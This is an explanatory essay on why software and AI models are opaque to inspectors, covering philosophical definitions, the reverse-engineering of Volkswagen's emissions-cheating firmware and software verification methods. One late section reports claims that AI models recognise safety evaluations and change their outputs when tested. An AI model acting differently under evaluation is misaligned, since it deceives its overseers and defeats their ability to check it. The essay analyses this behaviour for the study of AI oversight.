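# Opacity of software and AI models from missing tools, computing, data and expertise

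## What it means to call software or a model opaque

Software or a model is opaque when it is hard to find out how it works or why it gave a particular result. Philosophers of science applied the word to computer simulations, which involve far more calculations than anyone could follow. Engineers, auditors, regulators and courts face the same difficulty with ordinary software and AI models. Part of the difficulty comes from the limits of the human mind, but much of it arises because the inspector lacks a copy of the code, tools for reading it, enough computing power, or training in that kind of system. An inspector here is anyone who tries to find out how the system works, from its own developer to an expert witness.

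### Code, binaries and weights

Programmers write a conventional program as source code, which is text in a programming language, with names and comments that explain what each part is for. A compiler turns that text into a binary, the numeric instructions that a processor executes. This usually removes the comments and most of the names. Companies commonly ship only the binary, so a buyer can have a complete, working program but be able to read very little of it. Firmware, the software stored inside a device such as a router or an engine controller, also normally reaches the buyer as a binary.

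A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI models, divides up differently. Its source code lays out a scheme of arithmetic and is often short. What the network does with an input depends on its weights, the numbers that fill in the scheme, and nobody writes those by hand. Developers collect training data (texts, images or other examples) and run a procedure that adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit the examples better. When the finished network processes an input, each of its units produces an intermediate number, its activation. A simple unit with two inputs computes

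$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b),$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$ and the offset $b$ come from training. With weights of 0.5 and −1 and an offset of 0.2, the inputs 2 and 0.4 give an activation of 0.8. A different input would give a different activation, while the weights stay as they are. Anyone can check that sum. But a large model contains billions of weights, and none of them carries a name or a comment.

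An inspector with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the inspector read and alter the internals, such as the source code of a program or the weights and activations of a network. Someone who has a program's binary but not its source code has a level of access between the two.

### Three definitions

Most of the philosophical debate starts from a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009, *Synthese*). Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) Calling a program opaque in this sense is therefore incomplete without saying to whom and when. The engineers who wrote the firmware of an engine controller may know nearly everything about it,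 while the driver knows almost nothing, and a regulator who obtains the documentation may then know things she did not know before. Humphreys kept a stronger term, essential opacity, for processes that X could never fully know, given X's nature.

The relevant elements depend on the kind of process. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader may count a step as part of the justification and another may find it trivial enough to leave out. For simulations, he had in mind the individual computations, which run too fast and in too complex a pattern for any person or group to reproduce.

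Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, redefined opacity in terms of justification. They treat a computation as a long argument from assumptions to a result, so the relevant elements are the steps of that argument. X can fail to know the steps in two ways. She may lack access to them, for instance because the machine generates and discards them faster than she can keep up. Or she may have access to every step but be unable to survey them, meaning check them all in a finite time. They define a process as opaque to X at t when X does not have access to and cannot survey all the steps of the justification. The "and" is a little misleading, since their explanation suggests that either failure is enough.

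*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) traces the idea of surveying to an older dispute about computer-assisted proof. Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that worked through more than 1,000 configurations, which no mathematician could have done by hand in a reasonable time. Durán and Formanek give an example at the other extreme, a machine-code program that prints "hello world". The program is not opaque to someone who already understands the processor's circuits, because she can justify every step of its execution. Their version is less vague than Humphreys's because it specifies what X would have to do to know the process.

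Beisbart accepts that Durán and Formanek's definition is clearer than Humphreys's. He argues that Humphreys's version faces a dilemma about the size of an "element". If the elements are large, such as the state of the simulated system at each moment, there are few enough for a scientist to know them, and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Durán and Formanek avoid this dilemma because nobody can check the whole computation by hand, however it is divided. But simulation scientists have long known that they cannot verify their programs by hand, which is why they test them against problems with known solutions, and Beisbart thinks an account of opacity based only on this inability is incomplete.

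To show what the earlier definitions leave out, he imagines a super-scientist called Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. Susan knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next. But she may not grasp that the first fact is a reason for the second, or be able to tell what would have happened if one of the calculations had gone wrong. She has all the knowledge those definitions require, but she still does not understand why the result came out as it did.

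Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition corrects both earlier versions by requiring understanding as well as checked steps, and by treating opacity as a matter of degree. His running example is HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, which projected that average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist who understood that figure could say roughly how it would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what change to the model would lower it to 0.32 metres.

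She could also run the model again with the clouds altered, but reruns take processor time, which she may not have. Beisbart makes this point in reply to the objection that reruns make simulations fairly easy to understand. He cites a measurement of about four hours for one simulated month, with a low-resolution version of the model on one type of processor. At that rate, the 110 years of the sea-level forecast would take about 220 days. He therefore counts a shortage of computing power among the things that keep a simulation opaque.

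Beisbart's definition has a drawback for anyone interested in inspection, because he measures the difficulty faced by average scientists who have built the system themselves, know its variables and implementation, and have just run it for the first time. He expects laypeople to do no better, which is surely right, but an outsider who has never seen the code has a different problem from a builder who cannot follow it. It seems best to combine Humphreys's X and t with Beisbart's degrees, and to call a system more or less opaque to a given inspector at a given time. The same holds for machine learning. Beisbart thinks his account also applies there, but he leaves open whether machine learning is more opaque than simulation.

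### Four means of inspection: the Volkswagen case

How much an inspector can find out depends on the analysis tools, computing resources, and skilled people available, and on access to the object and its data. The discovery of Volkswagen's emissions cheating illustrates this, because several groups with different means examined the same family of cars and learned different things.

Before a diesel car goes on sale in the United States, it has to pass an emissions test on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a published speed profile while instruments measure the exhaust at the tailpipe. One such profile, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the weakness of this arrangement. Making the test public and standardized makes it fair and repeatable,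 but also lets a manufacturer write software that recognizes it. US law calls a mechanism that weakens emission controls in normal driving a defeat device, with exceptions such as protecting the engine. The regulators had accurate instruments, trained staff and the car itself, but they had only black-box access and saw only how the car responded to a test the manufacturer knew in advance, which makes a software defeat device almost impossible to find.

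For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues, engineers at West Virginia University working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on highways, city streets and mountain roads in California. One car exceeded the American limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the hill route, where its emissions were about ten times the limit. The two worst cars passed when tested on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory. One of them emitted 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre there, but averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre on a long drive between California and Washington State. The engineers called the cars Vehicles A, B and C; WVU Today's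 *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst as Volkswagens.

The new tool was the portable instrument, and the skill was that of professional engine testers. Neither was very expensive, and Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project's award at about $69,000. The team still had only black-box access, though they no longer gave the car the one input it was prepared for, so they could show that something was wrong but not what it was. Before the drives, they had checked each car's engine computer for fault codes and found none. When one car gave off extra nitrogen oxides while burning soot out of its filter, they could only speculate about the chemistry of the exhaust. Thompson and colleagues also acknowledged that testing three cars could not show how many others did the same.

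Volkswagen gave the first explanation in September 2015, after the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board demanded one. The company admitted that the cars contained defeat devices, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, and told the agencies about a second set of engine settings intended to run only during certification tests. The EPA's formal notice of 18 September covered 2.0-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, and EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts their emissions at up to 40 times the standard. The agencies could demand an answer, which is a kind of access the university engineers did not have. But outsiders still had few technical details of how the software distinguished a test from ordinary driving.

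Contag and colleagues got those details out of the firmware. One of them, Felix Domke, had already presented early findings with Daniel Lange on a Volkswagen Sharan. The team got firmware images from car tuners, enthusiasts who modify engine software for performance, and from a portal that Volkswagen runs for repair shops. From tuners' websites they also got function sheets, which are block diagrams of the engine controller's logic produced by its maker, Bosch. Since none of the sheets came directly from Bosch, the researchers could not be certain that they were genuine, so they compared key parts with the code. Their main tool was a disassembler, a program that turns a binary into readable instructions, and theirs happened to support the controller's processor. They had no easy way to run the firmware in an emulator, so they had to work out what it did from the code alone. That took people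 who could reverse-engineer binaries and who also understood diesel engines.

What they found carried the label "customer-specific acoustic condition", which suggests something to do with engine noise. When the engine starts, the software sets this condition to 1, meaning "test", provided that temperatures and air pressure lie within wide limits that ordinary driving also satisfies. It then records the time $t$ since the car first passed a set speed, and the distance $d$ covered. Later versions hold seven pairs of curves, which can each mark out a corridor around the course of an official test. A corridor $i$ drops out for good as soon as

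$$d < d_i^{\text{lower}}(t) \quad \text{or} \quad d > d_i^{\text{upper}}(t).$$

Once all the corridors have dropped out, the drive matches none of the stored tests, so the condition goes to 0 and the engine switches to its road settings. These can change fuel injection and the amount of exhaust gas that flows back into the engine to reduce nitrogen oxides. A few simpler triggers, such as a count of engine revolutions, also cause the switch. The software treats every drive as a test until it detects otherwise. One of the corridors followed FTP-75 to within 4.2 kilometres.

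The firmware also showed how the code had changed over time, which tailpipe measurements could not have revealed. The curve check first appears in an image from May 2007. Four images that seem to date from December 2014, after California's regulator had begun to investigate, added a check on the angle of the steering wheel.

To look beyond single cars, the researchers wrote a program called CurveDiff. It searches a binary for pairs of curve lookups that take the same time value, use different curves, and feed a range check on the distance. It flagged 406 potential defeat devices across 926 firmware images. Computing was their smallest problem, since analyzing an image was at least a hundred times faster than a test on the rollers.

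However, CurveDiff finds only devices that work with curves. In the diesel Fiat 500X, which has a Bosch controller of the same family, Contag and colleagues found none of the Volkswagen logic, but they did find a timer. It lets the car clean its nitrogen-oxide trap more often during the first 1,600 seconds after the engine starts, roughly the length of a standard test, than it does afterward. They found the timer by reading a function sheet and a firmware image by hand, so an inspector with CurveDiff but nobody able to read the sheet would have missed it.

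## Missing means of inspection and the limits of the inspector's mind

If an inspector misses the Fiat's timer because nobody on her team can read a function sheet, she could fix that shortage by paying to hire someone who can. Hiring would not enable her to check by hand every calculation behind a climate forecast, because that difficulty comes at least in part from human limits. Many real cases involve both kinds of problem, and philosophers disagree about where the boundary between them lies.

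### Essential, contingent and fundamental opacity

Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a person if her own nature prevents her from ever fully knowing it. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro (2024) contrasts this with ordinary opacity, which depends on the person's "state of knowledge" and can improve until she knows the whole process. Essential opacity depends only on her capacities, which San Pedro assumes stay the same over time. He reads Humphreys as saying that computer simulations are essentially opaque to all human beings.

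Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, find it odd that software can be opaque, because a program's code fixes how each step leads to the next, and anyone who has the code can look up the rules. The same holds for the code that trains and runs a neural network. Their first explanation is size. The simulation software of ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN near Geneva, has about a million lines of code, and they estimate that compiling it could produce up to a hundred million lines of machine instructions. No human will ever read them all. But the "Laplacean demon", which the mathematician Laplace imagined as an intelligence so vast that nothing would be uncertain to it, could work through the instructions one by one.

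Boge and Grünke therefore call opacity contingent if it depends on the actual epistemic conditions of a particular agent or community. They call it fundamental if it would affect any agent at all, whatever its cognitive powers. To make this exact, let $K(X,i,t)$ mean that X knows the item of information $i$ about a process $p$ at time $t$. Let $R(i,X,t)$ mean that the item is relevant to X, and $N(X,t)=n$ that X has the nature $n$ at that time. Opacity, essential opacity and fundamental opacity then come out as

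$$O(p,X,t) \leftrightarrow \exists i\,\big(N(X,t)=n \wedge \neg K(X,i,t) \wedge R(i,X,t)\big)$$

$$O_e(p,X) \leftrightarrow \forall t\,\exists i\,\big(N(X,t)=n \rightarrow \neg K(X,i,t) \wedge R(i,X,t)\big)$$

$$O_f(p) \leftrightarrow \forall X\,\forall t\,\exists i\,\big(N(X,t)=n \rightarrow \neg K(X,i,t) \wedge R(i,X,t)\big)$$

The first formula restates Humphreys's basic definition. The second means that as long as X keeps her nature, there is always some relevant item she does not know. The third means that this holds for everyone. Boge and Grünke are unsure whether anything is fundamentally opaque. Their candidate is a particle's exact velocity in Bohmian versions of quantum theory, because no conceivable experiment could reveal it. Simulations and machine learning are not fundamentally opaque, because the demon could follow them.

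"Contingent" is a very broad term here. It covers even Humphreys's essential opacity, since a being with a different nature could overcome it. It also covers both opacity that arises because the inspector lacks a file and opacity that arises because the inspector would need a bigger brain. Boge and Grünke's demon can't be used to separate these two cases, because it both calculates vastly faster than any human being and can find out the conditions under which an algorithm runs, which is a matter of access.

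The formula for essential opacity has a similar weakness. Boge and Grünke replaced "X cannot know" with "at no time does X know" to avoid strong claims about what is possible. But an outsider who never sees the source code of her car's firmware lacks a relevant item at every moment of her life. The formula therefore classes her case as essential opacity, even though access to a single file would have removed the opacity.

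Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* blurs the line in another way, by treating opacity as essential exactly to the extent that an agent has no realistic means of overcoming her constraints. A small regulator with no prospect of affording enough computing power would then face essential opacity. This may describe the regulator well, but it hides the fact that a larger budget would change that situation.

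"Resource-caused opacity" here means contingent opacity that would shrink if the inspector gained tools, computing power, access or skill while human mental capacities stayed the same. The label is descriptive and not a standard term.

### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

Existing classifications of opacity only partly match this category. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, looked at systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. She distinguished three kinds of opacity: intentional corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. Secrecy denies the inspector access and illiteracy is a lack of skill, so more resources would reduce both of these kinds. The third is harder to place, because a system's scale can exceed the inspector's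 computing budget as well as what a mind can follow. Burrell's list also omits some shortages. For example, a trained engineer may lawfully hold a binary but have no disassembler for its processor, which is a lack of tools rather than of skill or access.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, sorts cases of opacity by who does not know the reasons for a decision. If a bank refuses someone a credit card and tells her only that "the system has decided", she lacks information that the bank has or could get. Müller calls this shallow opacity and regards it as a matter of power. Under standard opacity, the analysts do not know the reasons either, because a neural network has extracted patterns that nobody chose. Müller wavers about how firm this barrier is. He says that it concerns what experts can know even after research, but soon afterward describes it as something an expert analyst can overcome.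 Both descriptions could be true at different times, depending on the tools the experts have.

Müller uses the term "deep opacity" for a barrier that no expert could remove. His examples concern personal data. Someone who holds an anonymized dataset may want to know what it could reveal about the people in it. A person's nationality may reveal very little, unless it is rare enough to identify her. The answer also depends on methods that nobody has invented yet and on other datasets that someone may later combine with this one. More computing power would not settle the question today, and neither would a greater intellect, unless it could foresee those inventions. The difficulty seems to come from how open-ended the question is, since an analyst can find out whether a particular method can identify anyone in a particular dataset.

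*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) distinguishes accidental from "per se" opacity, which is the closest existing parallel to the split between missing means of inspection and the limits of the inspector's mind. Accidental opacity comes from avoidable conditions such as poor documentation, bad interface design or institutional secrecy. Herrera and Calderón illustrate it with a welfare agency whose software rejects applicants without explanation until an audit leads the agency to give specific reasons and a way to appeal. "Per se" opacity belongs to complex models such as deep neural networks, whose workings remain obscure even to experts who can see them. Herrera and Calderón would reduce the accidental kind and manage the other through oversight. But to an expert, lacking a good tool for reading weights looks much the same as reaching the limit of human comprehension,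 so some opacity that seems "per se" may turn out to come from a shortage of tools.

All these accounts attribute opacity to something that a person or institution lacks or withholds. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from any agent's epistemic limitations or change when they do, and so cannot be explained by them. He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent. Newman (2016), in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, also denies that human limitations make simulations opaque, and blames poor software engineering.

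Whether Alvarado is right depends on what counts as a limitation of the agent. Suppose a developer has deleted the only copy of a model's training data. An inspector could not recover it with more expertise or intelligence, and it would be odd to call the loss a fact about her. Yet she would know what was in the data if she had it, so Humphreys's definition still fits her case. Alvarado's claim seems most useful as a warning about remedies, because some systems will stay opaque however much the inspector improves, and somebody has to build or document them differently.

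### Degrees of opacity

San Pedro argues that Humphreys's definitions allow for degrees of opacity, because opacity can vary with the person, the time and the process. On this view, a new tool can reduce opacity without revealing everything. Essential opacity also comes in degrees, but a person can reduce it only as far as her capacities allow.

His example is a pendulum of length $L$ swinging under gravity $g$. Its angle $\theta$ obeys

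$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta = 0.$$

San Pedro has a computer solve this numerically, in a long series of small steps, which makes the process opaque. A physicist knows, however, that $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$ when the swing is small. With that substitution the equation has a solution that fits on one line,

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cos\left(\sqrt{\frac{g}{L}}\;t\right),$$

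where $\theta_0$ is the angle at which the pendulum starts from rest. San Pedro counts this version as fully transparent. Nobody's brain has grown in the meantime. The physicist's expert knowledge has replaced an opaque process with a clear one.

With this replacement, the short formula is accurate only for small swings, because $\theta$ exceeds $\sin\theta$ by about half a percent at 10 degrees but by about 21 percent at 60 degrees. A mathematician who knows elliptic functions can write down an exact solution for wide swings too, so even here, what is opaque to X depends on what X has learned.

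San Pedro considers the objection that solving a problem with a formula is no longer computer simulation. He replies that choosing a model and simplifying it are part of simulating in the broad sense. He also raises a more serious worry, that expert knowledge may itself be opaque, in which case the physicist's shortcut moves the opacity elsewhere without removing it. He leaves open how to measure degrees of opacity, and for most systems no simplification removes it entirely.

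### A two-part test

To find out how much of a system's opacity comes from missing resources, one can imagine changing one thing at a time. In the first case, the inspector's memory, speed of thought and reasoning power stay the same, but she gains another means of inspection, such as a tool, more computing power, a missing file or an expert's help. In the second, she has only her original means of inspection but gains memory, speed or reasoning power. One then considers whether each change makes a particular question about the system easier to answer, and by how much.

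If extra means of inspection help, the opacity came at least partly from missing resources. If only a larger mind helps, the opacity is essential in Humphreys's sense. Often both help, because a tool can do some of what a larger mind would do, and sometimes neither helps. The inspector has to choose a question first, because results for the same system can differ from one question to another.

A binary without its source code is opaque mainly because inspectors lack the means to examine it. The researchers who examined Volkswagen's firmware had ordinary human minds, and they used a disassembler and function sheets to work out how it recognized a test. Someone who had memorized the processor's manual and could keep the whole program in her head could also have read the numbers directly. But the reason a programmer chose a certain threshold may have been in a comment that the compiler discarded.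 Thinking about the binary can't recover that comment, so the inspector needs the source code or the programmer.

Missing training data is an even purer case of missing access. Suppose a patient wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her medical records. With the data and a search program, an inspector could look. With only the finished weights, she has to reason backward through the training, which discards information as it goes. The standard procedure, as Boge and Grünke set it out, takes a batch of $m$ examples and changes the weights $\theta$ to

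$$\theta' = \theta - \varepsilon g, \qquad g = \frac{1}{m}\,\nabla_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\ln p\big(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)};\theta\big).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the desired output $y^{(i)}$ for the input $x^{(i)}$, $\varepsilon$ is a small step size, and $\nabla_{\theta}$ is the slope with respect to each weight. Only the average slope affects the update, so two examples with slopes of 2 and 4 move a weight as far as two examples with slopes of 1 and 5. Different training data can therefore lead to the same weights, and then even Laplace's demon could not tell from the weights alone which data the developer had used. Weights still carry some traces of the data, so a greater mind might infer some of the data from them.

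A processor that performs a billion steps a second finishes a simulation of a trillion steps in about 17 minutes. A person who checked one step a second without sleeping would need about 31,700 years. A thousand people could divide the work and finish in about 32 years, but each would have checked only a thousandth of the steps. An inspector who had to check for herself that every step was correct would therefore need a much faster mind.

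Few inspectors need to ask that question. An inspector who wants to know how a forecast would change with a different treatment of clouds can run the simulation again if she has more processor time. Boge and Grünke also mention more ordinary obstacles in the ATLAS software. Its modellers have to choose between rival models for some stages of a particle collision, and the effects of those choices are hard to foresee. The documentation is usually sloppy, and so many people contributed code that nobody can simply ask the developers. Better records would help an ordinary physicist with much of this.

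An inspector with full access to a model's trillion weights may still understand little of them. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people who are competent to understand such a system in principle may fail to do so in practice because it has too many weights and connections. Developers may also retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing it. An inspector who could hold all the weights in mind at once would not face these obstacles.

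Size is only part of the trouble, however. Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, observes that even in small networks, which people could inspect completely, it is not clear at first what the individual units are doing. A network for "exclusive or" shows what he means. Its output must be 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Boge and Grünke describe a network of this kind with two units between the inputs and the output, and the following choice of weights makes it work:

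$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

Anyone can check the outputs for the four possible pairs of inputs in a minute, but seeing why they are correct takes a little longer. The unit $h_1$ counts how many inputs are 1. The unit $h_2$ is 0 unless both inputs are 1, in which case subtracting it twice cancels the count.

Experiments can give ordinary minds this sort of insight into larger networks. Boge describes one by Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2018) on a network that sorted particle collisions by whether they involved new or known particles. When the physicists statistically erased the information about the masses of short-lived intermediate particles from the data, the network failed. This indicated that it had been inferring those masses, as physicists do. They could not have read this directly from a list of the weights. So a trillion visible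 weights are opaque partly because we lack methods and partly because we lack mental capacity, and it is hard to say how much each contributes.

### Skill as a resource and a state of mind

A reader who has never learned to program will understand little of even clear, well-commented code. A teacher or a hired programmer would help her. Greater intelligence might also help a bit, since a quick reader can guess a good deal from names and comments. But it is unclear whether the teacher has given her a new means of inspection or changed what her mind can do, and the test depends on distinguishing the two.

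San Pedro distinguishes a person's state of knowledge from the capacities that limit it. Learning a programming language changes what she knows but leaves her memory and reasoning ability much the same, so it makes sense to treat skill as a means of inspection. This is clearer when she hires a programmer, because she can then use the programmer's skill without any change in her own head.

Long practice blurs the boundary. An experienced programmer recognizes at a glance a common pattern that a beginner has to follow line by line, so she can keep more of a program in mind at once. Her capacity for thinking about code has grown, even if her general memory has not. But ordinary people can acquire this skill by training, and an organization can pay for more of it, so it would be misleading to class its absence with the inability to check a trillion steps.

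When inspectors can hire experts, opacity also depends on whose knowledge counts. Beisbart cites the philosopher Imbert's point that experts from several fields often run a simulation together, and that expertise in one field is not enough to understand the whole. The Volkswagen investigation likewise needed people who knew binaries and others who knew diesel engines. A team can understand a system that no single member understands, so a system may be opaque to everyone who works at a regulatory agency without being opaque to the agency as a whole.

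### Whether a tool's verdict counts as knowledge

Philosophers of mathematics had a version of this argument about tools. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. According to Beisbart's summary, Tymoczko (1979) held that a proof is surveyable only if mathematicians can check it definitively by hand, and that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof fails this requirement. Teller (1980) objected that mathematicians did survey every configuration in the proof, using a computer.

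The choice between Teller's view and Tymoczko's affects the test. If Teller is right, an inspector who runs a reliable checking program over a trillion-step simulation has surveyed it, and what looked like essential opacity was a shortage of tools. On Tymoczko's view, she knows that a program has approved the simulation, but its steps are as opaque to her as before. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán defends computational reliabilism, which is closer in spirit to Teller's view. He holds that someone can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without showing how its internal mechanisms produced it.

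Both sides can be right about different questions. Suppose an engineer has good evidence that CurveDiff, the program that searched firmware for defeat devices, rarely errs. Then she can know from its output which firmware images deserve attention, but she does not yet know what the curves are for and cannot explain the result to a court. It seems reasonable to say that she knows the tool's answer but not the steps behind it.

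An inspector who uses a tool also inherits any opacity it has. Boge notes that machine-learning libraries compute many standard mathematical functions only approximately, by methods that users normally cannot see, and that the hardware introduces further deviations. He adds that makers of measuring instruments typically have only a limited understanding of how their own products work in detail. Scientists still trust such instruments after evaluating their uncertainties, and an inspector can do the same with software, but the evaluation takes skill and time.

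### Complete knowledge without understanding

Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every step of a simulation and still does not understand the outcome. Her case raises a different problem for the test. Beisbart thinks it is fairly easy to know why a simulation gave its result if the explanation stays at the level of the model. A scientist needs to know the starting state, the rules of the model, and that the program solves the equations well enough, and can even take this on someone else's word. Explanations in terms of the hardware or the individual computations are too detailed for a human to know.

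Understanding why an outcome occurred takes more. Beisbart borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Hills. His sea-level example requires two of them, both very demanding: inferring how the outcome would change under altered assumptions, and inferring which assumptions would have led to a different outcome.

More processor time would help Susan somewhat, because she could do new runs to find out what happens under altered assumptions, one case at a time. More memory or speed in checking steps would help little, because she already has plenty of both. She lacks an understanding of how the steps work together. Someone who has checked the "exclusive or" network on all four pairs of inputs, but has not noticed that one unit counts and the other corrects, lacks the same kind of understanding on a small scale.

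Anyone who appeals to "more mental capacity" therefore has to specify which capacity. Boge and Grünke expect that Laplace's demon would find any algorithm easy, and it would if the task were to know every step. A demon that only recorded and checked the steps could end up like Susan. A demon could also calculate every variation of the simulation instantly, and Beisbart accepts calculation as one way to reach conclusions about altered cases. The demon would then have all the answers about those cases, but it is less clear whether it would also see which facts were the reasons for which others.

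### Full access and behaviour in deployment

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that an evaluator with full access to an AI model, including its weights and training logs, may still be unable to predict how it will behave once people are using it, because the model may detect the evaluation and respond to it. Rost calls this adversarial opacity, and cites findings that leading AI models recognize safety evaluations with nearly 80 percent accuracy and adjust their outputs. The argument is conceptual and draws on other people's experiments. Rost did not test it with evaluators who had full access.

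Volkswagen's firmware also behaved differently when tested, yet researchers who read it found the code responsible. Like firmware, a network with fixed weights can be read without being changed. Its output in deployment depends on those weights, the input, and any random choices the software makes when generating a reply. An evaluator who could reproduce realistic inputs, or find the activations that distinguish a test from ordinary use, could predict much of its behaviour.

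The evaluator therefore mostly lacks means, some of which are unavailable for now. No tool yet interprets a large network as reliably as a disassembler decodes a binary, and nobody can collect in advance everything that users will type. These future inputs resemble Müller's future datasets, which more money or intelligence cannot supply today. Rost is right that handing over the weights does not solve the problem by itself. Rost also says that disclosure changes the disclosed behaviour. This does not apply to the copy the evaluator holds, but it could apply to a later model trained partly on published accounts of the tests.

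## Tools for inspecting conventional software

Inspectors have many more tools for conventional software than for trained networks, because programmers have been looking for mistakes in their own code since the first computers. The main methods are testing, static analysis, symbolic execution, decompilation and formal proof. They need different materials, and each can miss defects that another would find.

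### Five methods on one small program

Suppose a program reads a whole number $x$, stored in 32 bits, from a car's pedal sensor and sets the throttle opening $y$ as a percentage. If $x$ is greater than 1,000, it sets $y$ to 60, and otherwise to 20. It then checks whether $3x$ equals 36,963 and, if so, sets $y$ to 100. The specification, which describes what the program should do, requires that $y$ never exceed 80. The second check is therefore a defect, which affects only the input 12,321.

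A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and compares each output with the specification. She needs only black-box access, and a failed test is hard to dispute because anyone can repeat it. But a passed test covers only the input she tried. The chance that a random 32-bit number is 12,321 is about one in 4.3 billion, and trying every number at a thousand tests a second would take about 50 days. If she also has the source code, she can measure coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that her tests have executed. Inputs of 500 and 5,000 never trigger the second check, so a coverage report would show a line that has not run.

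A static analyser examines code without running it. One common kind tracks the range of values each variable could have. After the first check $y$ lies between 20 and 60, and after the second between 20 and 100, so the analyser warns that $y$ may exceed 80. It does not identify the input responsible, and it can raise false alarms. If the programmer had written $2x = 36{,}963$, no whole number could satisfy the check, but an analyser that only tracks ranges would give the same warning. A large program can produce thousands of warnings, and many analysers reduce the number by ignoring some kinds of defect.

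Symbolic execution treats $x$ as an algebraic unknown and follows one route through the program at a time, collecting the conditions for taking it. The route to the defect requires $x > 1{,}000$ and $3x = 36{,}963$. A program called a constraint solver finds that 12,321 satisfies both conditions, and the inspector can use that number as a test. If the second condition were $2x = 36{,}963$, the solver would establish that no whole number satisfies it, so there would be no false alarm. The method has trouble with loops, which can create a new route at every repetition, and with conditions that are hard to solve. For example, if a program compares a cryptographic hash of a long password with a stored value, the solver is unlikely to find the password.

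An inspector who has only a binary usually starts with a disassembler, like the one the researchers used on Volkswagen's firmware, or with a decompiler, which goes further and reconstructs something like source code. The decompiler identifies which bytes are instructions, how the jumps between them form branches and loops, and which memory locations serve as variables. For the throttle program, it might return a line such as "if v1 * 3 == 36963 then v2 = 100". The decompiler made up the names v1 and v2, and its output doesn't explain why the programmer chose 36,963. Decompilers sometimes mistake data for instructions, and some manufacturers scramble their binaries to cause more of these errors.

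For a formal proof, the inspector needs the code, a specification written in logic, and usually a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of her reasoning. Here she would try to prove that $y$ is at most 80 for every $x$, and would get stuck at the second check. A successful proof would cover all 4.3 billion inputs, but only for the properties in the specification. *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (Symons and Horner, 2019) points out that software can satisfy its specification and still do other things, such as giving an attacker a hidden way in. If the specification left out the 80 percent limit, the proof could succeed despite the defect.

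These tools also have a limit that better engineering cannot remove. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a version of it for static analysis, which they define as finding true statements about a program, and for verification, which means checking a supplied statement. An automatic tool that always finishes must therefore sometimes miss defects, raise false alarms or give no answer, though it may still do very well on a particular program.

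### Counting the paths

A path is one complete route through a program from start to finish. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that programs have so many paths that nobody can know how errors are distributed in most scientific software. Each two-way branch doubles the number of paths, so a program with $n$ independent branches in sequence has

$$N = 2^n.$$

They estimate that typical software has one such branch for every ten lines. A program of 1,000 lines, which is very short by scientific standards, then has 100 branches and $2^{100} \approx 1.27 \times 10^{30}$ paths. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take

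$$\frac{1.27 \times 10^{30}}{10^{9}} \approx 1.27 \times 10^{21} \text{ seconds} \approx 4 \times 10^{13} \text{ years},$$

or about 3,000 times the present age of the universe.

Symons and Horner assume only one test a second, because someone has to design each test and analyze the result. They conclude that the largest program anyone could test completely has about 300 lines and roughly $10^8$ paths, and that testing it would take five to ten years. Their arithmetic is slightly off, since $2^{30}$ is about $10^9$, and that many tests would take 34 years. The error hardly affects their argument, because a billionfold increase in speed lets a tester cover only 30 more branches in the same time, and doubling the number of computers adds only one. Symons and Horner (2016), in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, add that some programs, such as large climate simulations,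 are hard to test in pieces because each step depends on the state left by earlier steps.

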